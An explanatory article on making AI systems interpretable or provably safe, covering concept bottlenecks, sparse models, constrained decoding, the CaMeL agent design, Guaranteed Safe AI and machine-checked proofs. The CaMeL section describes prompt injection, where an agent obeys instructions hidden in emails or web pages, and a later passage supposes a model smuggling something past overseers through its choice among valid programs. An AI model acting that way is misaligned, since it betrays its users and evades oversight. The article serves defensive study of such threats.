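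Swapping the two is only one of many possibilities. A scene can contain a pedestrian, a red light, both, or neither. When it contains neither, the network must report that correctly, because any other report would make the car stop. In each of the other three situations, it can report any of the three combinations that mean "stop". That gives $3^3=27$ ways to label the four situations that always lead to the correct decision, and only one is the intended one.

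Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four conditions, which concern the rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's design. All four are present here. The rule treats the two concepts alike, the images come with nothing but a decision, the objective scores only that decision, and the network is flexible enough to produce any of the 27 readings. Changing one condition rules some of them out:

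| What the designer adds | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| The four situations must stay distinguishable | 6 |
| A second rule: an ambulance stops only for pedestrians | 4 |
| Labels for red lights | 4 |
| Both the second rule and the labels | 1 |
| Two detectors, each shown only its own part of the image | 1 |

In the second row, the network is trained so that a decoder can reconstruct the image from its concepts. This stops the network from merging situations but not from swapping them, since a swap loses no information. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels. Labels for one concept only partly constrain the other. For example, a network trained with labels for red lights can still be wrong about pedestrians whenever the light is red. The method in the last row works only if a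 designer can find the traffic light in the image without the network's help and no pedestrian appears in that part of the image.

A shortcut does no harm until someone reuses the concepts. If a company installs the swapped network and the rule in the table in an ambulance, the ambulance will wait at red lights on empty roads and drive on when a pedestrian is in front of it. A formal proof that the rules always stop the vehicle for a pedestrian would still be valid, because it applies to whatever the network classifies as a pedestrian.

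This is another form of the problem of non-identifiable physical parameters, and researchers have responded similarly. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes BEARS, which uses Bayesian estimation to detect and reduce shortcuts, and RSBench, which formally checks whether a task allows them. Concept bottlenecks are more vulnerable to shortcuts than systems with fixed rules because they also learn the final layer, so a wrong concept and a wrong rule can compensate for each other. The same paper reports a proof that the data determine the concepts if there is no such compensating pair in which each situation always gets the same wrong reading.

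### More readable neurons

Language models have no short list of concepts that a designer could base a bottleneck on. Researchers have instead changed the network to make its parts easier to label afterwards.

A single neuron in an ordinary language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this at the AI company Anthropic. They replaced the standard activation function with

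$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

which multiplies each neuron's activity by its share of the total after exponentiation. Activity in a single neuron passes almost unchanged, so $(4,0,0,0)$ stays at about $(4,0,0,0)$. Activity spread over four neurons shrinks, so $(1,1,1,1)$ becomes $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. Training therefore has a reason to give each feature its own neuron.

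Some of the researchers then spent a minute or two on each of several hundred neurons without knowing which model it came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons was about 35 per cent in the ordinary version and about 60 per cent in the modified one. In the largest model, with 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33 and 42 per cent. That difference could be chance, since it amounts to about five neurons out of the 60 they examined from each version.

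SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the activities to a standard size. But rescaling also restores the spread-out patterns that SoLU has shrunk. After normalisation, neurons that had seemed to have one meaning responded weakly to many unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the model still used the hidden features and that these had become harder to find. They later lost confidence in the test, since little can be inferred about a neuron's weaker responses from its strongest ones.

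Researchers usually break a model's activity into more readable features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train afterwards. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own neurons give descriptions just as sparse as the autoencoder's, which also weakens the premise that ordinary neurons are a poor place to look for readable features.

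### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

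One task was to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, whichever had opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. To check that this was the real mechanism, Gao and colleagues froze every part of the model outside the circuit at its average activity, and the model could still do the task. When they disabled only the circuit, performance dropped sharply.

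Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They explained three circuits in detail, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models.

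### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Other groups have put named concepts directly into language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) does this for text classification and generation, and reports classification accuracy competitive with that of ordinary models. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such models often lose accuracy, because a fixed list of concepts leaves out information the task needs.

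The most ambitious attempt is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Its list has over 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, the model splits its score for each possible next word, $y$, into a sum:

$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a remainder that no concept explains. Suppose the score for "penalty" is 2.8, made up of 2.0 from "sports", 0.5 from "law" and a remainder of 0.3. Removing "sports" at this layer lowers the score to 0.8, and a person can calculate that beforehand.

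The concept layer, which takes up 4 per cent of the parameters, seems to reduce capability only modestly. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computation, and report a small reduction that stayed constant with scale. Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Some of that gap presumably comes from the shorter training rather than the concepts.

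| Approach | What people can read | Largest size reported | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Some individual neurons | 50 billion parameters | None measurable after normalisation |
| Weight-sparse models | Whole circuits for simple tasks | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Steerling-8B | Each concept's contribution to an output | 8 billion parameters | Small and fixed, as far as tested |

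Madsen and colleagues point out that the sum can be exact even when the names are wrong. They call the accuracy of the arithmetic causal faithfulness and the accuracy of the names semantic faithfulness. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also encodes gender. The predicted effect of removing it would still be exactly right, but an editor who meant to remove sports would unknowingly remove information about gender too.

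The concept names are generated automatically. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, software grouped the tags into concepts, and a second model labelled the training text. In the quality checks, a label counted as successful if the concept was at least minimally present in the passage. Madsen and colleagues also tested with human readers whether the concept names make sense. This is a useful check on the vocabulary, but the leaky "sports" concept would pass it because its name is clear.

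### Tested and untested labels

A tested label can help researchers predict a model's mistakes, as Gao and colleagues showed with nested lists. Their model completes Python lists that need either one closing bracket or two. The circuit they found contains a signal for nesting depth, which the model computes by averaging the opening brackets over all the text so far. If the signal works this way, a long nested list can produce a weaker signal than a short flat one. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but the same two in 40 tokens average 0.05, less than the 0.1 for a flat list with one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

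An engineer who knows this can predict which inputs will fail and why, and judge whether a proposed repair addresses the cause. If the label "nesting depth" had only been guessed from a few examples, it would have seemed right on every short list, and the engineer would have had no reason to try long ones.

An untested label is still useful because an investigator may find a fault faster by starting with the concept called "pedestrian" than by searching thousands of unnamed numbers. But an investigator who sees a correct-looking value under a familiar name will probably look elsewhere for the fault, even if the label is wrong. They may also rely on a correction that changes more than the name suggests.

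If people will only read a concept's label, an engineer should check it against labelled cases where the concept appears without the features that usually accompany it, or the reverse, such as pedestrians at green lights. If people will also correct the label, the engineer should make single corrections and measure how each changes the final answer. Both checks have to be repeated after retraining, because the architecture does not fix what a learned concept means.

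## What can be hard-coded for general-purpose AI

Most of the structure in the earlier examples came from knowing how one process works. Engineers know that sugar can't vanish from a tank and that a wet road lengthens a car's stopping distance. A general-purpose model, such as a chatbot's language model, has no governing equations. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and no conservation law connects a question to its correct answer.

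The tasks of general-purpose AI are also open-ended. A verifier can check a system over a defined range of inputs, such as every level of demand between 60 and 100 per cent of normal, but nobody can define the range of requests that people will type into a chatbot, let alone the acceptable answers to each.

Harm is even harder to write as a constraint. A machine can measure whether a temperature exceeds a limit, but the harm a sentence does depends on who reads it and what they do next. "Take two tablets" may be good advice for an adult and dangerous for a small child. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Formalising this rule would require a very detailed model of the world, and people would still disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require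 a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable proxy, such as the number of complaints, may track harm in ordinary use but stop doing so once a system optimises for the proxy (Goodhart's law).

Designers can still hard-code the form of a model's output and the actions it may take. More ambitiously, they can require a proof that its work meets a specification.

### Output that fits a grammar

A language model writes one token at a time. In constrained decoding, software works out before each step which tokens could still lead to text that fits a given grammar. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. If the model finishes, the output fits the grammar whatever the model's weights are, so this is a hard constraint on form. Companies use it mainly to get JSON, a format of labelled fields that other programs can read.

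Suppose the correct answer to a question is 42. The model gives 42 a probability of 0.5, 41 a probability of 0.2, and "The", which would begin a sentence, a probability of 0.3. If a grammar allows only numbers, the decoder removes "The" and divides the other probabilities by 0.7 so that they sum to 1. The probability of 42 rises to 0.71 and that of 41 to 0.29. Both grow by the same factor because the grammar has no information about which number is correct.

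Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general version of this. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$ on the way to the correct answer $Y^*$. Then

$$P_{\text{constrained}}(Y^*)=\frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}\ \ge\ P(Y^*),$$

since no $Z_t$ exceeds 1. The constraint therefore can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that the grammar permits it and that the model has done the same reasoning beforehand.

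The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, and whether constrained decoding helps or hurts can depend on that marking rule. If "The" would have led to "The answer is 42", a human marker would have given the unconstrained model 0.8, and the constraint would have lowered its score to 0.71.

Published results conflict on whether constrained decoding lowers accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same, with gains of up to 17.4 per cent. In one task, models reasoned freely about how to join the last letters of several names, and a second step extracted the answer from that reasoning. Constraining the second step raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points in all six models. They attribute most of the losses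 in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, after measuring the effect of asking for JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it with a grammar. Asking changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing the grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in one model, 25.3 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 4.4 in a third model, though that last measurement was noisy.

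One possible explanation is that the grammar interferes with reasoning, which Nguyen and colleagues assume does not happen in their proof. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) notes that a small model may need to write down partial sums before it answers, and a rigid format can force those notes into fields designed for software. The model may then return a wrong answer in a valid format, which is harder to notice than broken JSON. A cautious engineer would let the model reason freely, constrain only the final answer, and measure that model's accuracy both ways.

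More specific grammars can help when the task is to produce structured data. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested models on requests that each came with a schema, a list of the required fields and their types. Every model did better with a grammar built from the schema than with a general JSON grammar, and better with the JSON grammar than with none. These grammars don't ensure that the model chooses the right action, so a model that should cancel a flight can still return a well-formed request to book one.

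### Code that fits its types

Programming languages have rules beyond their grammars, and *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) enforces some of them during decoding. A type system records what kind of value each part of a program holds, such as a number or text, and rejects operations that don't fit. In the paper's example, the variable `num` holds a number, but the function `parseInt` requires text. The grammar allows `parseInt(num, 10)`, but the program won't compile. The method searches for operations that turn a number into text, which steers the model to `num.toString()`.

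Type constraints are a large improvement on grammar alone, because 94 per cent of the compilation errors in the tests were type errors and only 6 per cent were syntax errors. When models wrote new code or translated it between languages, type constraints cut compilation errors by more than half. The guarantee covers only programs that the model finishes, in the part of TypeScript that the method supports.

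The number of programs that worked correctly rose much less, by 3.5 to 5.5 per cent in relative terms. If 60 programs in 100 worked before, 62 or 63 would work afterwards. A function that should return a price including tax can return the price without it and still pass every type check, because both are numbers. The gain in working programs was much larger, 37 per cent on average, when the task was to repair code that didn't compile.

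### Fixed permissions for agents

A language model that can send messages or move money, called an agent, can do more damage than one that only writes text. An agent also reads web pages and emails from strangers, and may treat instructions in them as if they came from its user. Training makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, propose a design called CaMeL that rules out much of it in ordinary code. One language model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a short program. Another, the reader, extracts information from untrusted documents but can't take any action. If a user asks the agent to send a report to the person named in some meeting notes, the program might be

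```
notes   = open_file("meeting notes")
address = reader.extract(notes, type = email_address)
send(report, to = address)
```

A conventional interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks that record against a policy before every action. The planner wrote the program without seeing the notes, so nothing in them can add a step. The report also can't go to anyone the policy forbids. The permissions and the order of the steps hold for any text the reader returns, just as the sugar account in the serial bioreactor model holds for any growth rate the network returns.

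The reader can still return the wrong address, and the interpreter will catch the mistake only if the policy excludes that recipient. It can also return a misleading summary, which no permission rule would catch. If the planner misinterprets the request, the interpreter will run the wrong program, though the same policy will still apply. Somebody also has to write the policies, and strict ones will interrupt the user with requests for approval.

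On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent with its guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. This is a modest loss for a guarantee against a whole class of failures. Part of the loss comes from the design, because the planner has no access to the contents of emails and so can't plan for a request such as "do whatever this email asks".

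### Guaranteed Safe AI

CaMeL restricts what an agent does, but permitted actions can still have bad consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about the consequences. They use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of designs with three components, each of which can be more or less rigorous:

| Component | What it provides | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What would happen if the AI did this | A trained black-box simulator | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
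| Safety specification | Which outcomes are acceptable | Rules in plain language that another AI interprets | A formal account of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Evidence that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | A few improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

As with a safety filter, the AI can remain a black box, because the proof may cover only its output. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1 per cent.

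People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list the things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier prove the system's actions safe whichever one happens. For a self-driving car, the list might include the driver in the next lane braking, speeding up or changing lanes. This avoids guessing how likely each action is, but the longer the list, the fewer actions the verifier can prove safe. If the model assumes that every other driver could swerve at any moment, staying parked may be the only provably safe plan.

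Specifications with learned parts raise the same problems as other learned components. One proposal is to write the rule in formal logic but use a neural network to recognise a concept such as "injured". The proof then applies to whatever the network classifies as injured, just as the ambulance rule depended on what a network classified as a pedestrian. Another proposal is to learn what people want from their choices. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited data of most kinds doesn't single out one set of preferences, so the specification has the identifiability problem too.

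*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) suggests a narrower definition of harm, which counts only injuries the AI's action causes to someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The rule limits the probability of such injuries. An engineer could apply it to a robot arm. But inaction never counts as harm under this rule, so a medical system that detects a dangerous drug combination and gives no warning would satisfy it.

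### Objections about the world model

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI mostly attack the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson uses the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would not address the other 80 per cent.

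Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects to the whole design in *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." An engineer who has proved that an AI is safe in a world model must still convince people that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

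*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model must be accurate but need not be precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without giving the exact temperature. If a model's range of possibilities always includes what actually happens, anything proved safe for the whole range is safe in reality. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

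This answers the demand for a perfect model but doesn't show that anyone can build a model that is both sound and useful. For DNA synthesis, Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, the leading simulation of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The reply is that a synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that might let a virus enter human cells, even though this would also block some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds thinks even proofs of this kind are far beyond current science. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That proof would be much easier, and feasible, because it covers only those pathogens.

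Where a world model is wrong only occasionally, Dalrymple and colleagues show how to discount the proof. If the model errs with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then people should have a confidence of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

in a policy proved safe for $n$ steps. Take a controller that acts once a second, with a model that errs at most once in a million steps. The formula gives 92 per cent for a day and 7 per cent for a month. These are minimums, since many errors do no harm, but they show how quickly a strong guarantee can become a weak one. Proving safety again each morning doesn't help by itself, because thirty days at 92 per cent still multiply to 7 per cent. It helps if the operators use each day's measurements to find and correct errors in the model.

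Advocates therefore add a monitor that compares the world with the model's predictions and switches to a backup controller when they diverge. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. This answers a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* who objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. A more serious difficulty is that a monitor, like a safety filter, needs a safe fallback. A power grid can fall back on conventional control, but a backup controller can't undo a conversation in which a chatbot has persuaded someone to do something dangerous.

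The defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down for others to inspect. This is a real advantage over tests with unstated assumptions. They concede that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, but recommend it for electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists already understand well.

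### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to build this is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would let another AI act only within proven limits. It was meant to outperform existing methods in at least one field, such as balancing a power grid.

Even this plan accepted part of Sutton's argument against hand-written knowledge. Dalrymple quoted *The Bitter Lesson* to support his claim that the language for describing the world "cannot be hard-coded by humans." ARIA would instead build a general framework that hard-codes only the rules for writing models and checking proofs. AI systems and human experts would use it to write models together, and people would audit the results.

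The programme set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation that would train AI models to do this work. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would soon acquire many of the needed abilities. The money went to tools for writing models and checking proofs. In this case, scale made it unnecessary to train specialised AI models, and the proof checker became more important as a result.

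The programme's goals changed too. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a revised thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Its first focus is cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects sharing £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

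Cybersecurity is urgent because AI has become good at finding flaws in software. The objection about world models is also weakest in this field, since a program is already a formal object. An attack over a network works by sending inputs that make the program do something its designers didn't intend. If engineers can prove that no input does so, they rule out that kind of attack. The programme has started with cybersecurity and plans to extend its methods to energy and transport, where more of the physical world has to be modelled.

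Such proofs have been rare because they take so much work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, notes that verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. It also cites a test in which general-purpose models had to write programs from 12,504 formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in one verification language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in Lean. Those results date from 2025, and AI has since produced much harder proofs.

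ARIA acknowledges that the specification may be incomplete, the description of possible attacks may omit some, and assumptions about the surrounding hardware and software may prove false in use. It therefore plans eight-week cycles in which each team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, and an independent group with full access to the work tries to break it in the seventh.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of general models. Conventional programs are unlikely to match machine learning at what it does best, so people will keep using unverified models. A verified firewall can limit the damage an agent does to other computers but can't ensure that the agent gives sound advice.

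### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of an opaque model producing something that people can trust. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which Anthropic's model Claude had helped find. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

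This didn't require anyone to understand or trust Claude, because Lean's kernel, a small central program, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects an invalid step whether a person, a neural network or a random process wrote it. Dalrymple points out that such a checker is much harder for a model to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

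What the mathematicians did have to trust is short. The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function $\zeta$ of a complex number $s$, and says that

$$\zeta(s)=0\ \text{ and }\ s\neq-2,-4,-6,\dots\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

People have to check that the Lean file states this and defines $\zeta$ correctly. For large $s$, $\zeta(s)$ is the infinite sum $1+1/2^s+1/3^s+\dots$, but the sum doesn't converge where the interesting zeros are, so mathematicians extend the function by other means. Lean's library gives a non-convergent sum the value zero. If someone defined $\zeta$ by the sum alone, it would be zero at $s=0.7$, and the kernel would correctly certify a one-line disproof of a statement labelled "Riemann hypothesis". Mathematicians can catch such a mistake because the definitions are short and many people use them.

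People can also use the machine's proof as a starting point for understanding. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

### Why a theorem is easier to specify than safe conduct

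A theorem is about objects that exist only through their definitions, so nobody has to measure $\zeta$ with a sensor, and a transistor fault can't change its zeros. The Riemann hypothesis has also had an agreed meaning since 1859. Mathematicians would accept any valid proof of it, however long or ugly, so its statement specifies everything a proof has to achieve.

Software is already harder. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes how developers of Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library present in nearly every computer, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original:

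$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x))=x\quad\text{for every file }x .$$

This property is valuable for any compression program, but a program that leaves every file unchanged, and so compresses nothing, also has it. The equation also doesn't limit how much memory the program uses or specify how it should handle a damaged file. An engineer has to think of each such requirement and add it.

Most requirements for an assistant's conduct are unstated. A person who asks for the cheapest flight to Rome probably doesn't want one with a 20-hour stop, one that lands after the meeting, or one bought with somebody else's money. Each of these requirements is easy to write down once somebody has thought of it, but the list is open-ended, and a capable system that searches hard for the lowest price is likely to find a flight that violates a requirement nobody wrote down. Whether the assistant has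 behaved well also depends on what happens after it acts, which a proof can cover only by using a world model.

A certificate for one output doesn't cover the model's other outputs. A correct proof from Claude, for example, doesn't guarantee that Claude's next email will be honest or its next program safe.

### Opacity and the trusted base

Ammann's thesis is that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then understand and audit. The specs and assumptions, the proof checker, and the hardware it runs on form the trusted base, which is everything a guarantee relies on without proof.

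The model that found the proof is as opaque as before, but people can rely on a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding any of the model, and the trusted base is small enough to read. This is an improvement on the hybrid models, where a flexible network could compensate for errors in the equations and still predict well. The network can't do this when a kernel checks the full proof, although a wrong definition can still make the result worthless.

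Proving that an output has some property may leave other important things about it unchecked. Many programs can satisfy the same specification, and a model could smuggle something past its overseers through its choice among them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The model could then only give the one correct answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This would work for some mathematical questions, but a useful program is almost never the only one that meets its specification. The problem hardly arises for theorems, since people can use the result and discard the proof.

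The trusted base also needs maintenance. Ammann suggests verifying proof checkers, because AI will soon produce so many proofs that any flaw in a checker will be more likely to matter. Anyone who receives a proof also needs good reason to think that it describes the system they have and not a different version. Both are ordinary engineering problems, and cryptography can help with the second.

The size of the trusted base is a harder limit. For a firewall, the base includes a specification, a list of possible attacks and a description of the processor, all of which specialists can inspect. For an assistant that advises millions of people, it would have to include a model of how they respond to advice. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable, and note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. A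 guarantee that relied on one would have a trusted base containing a system as hard to understand as the assistant.
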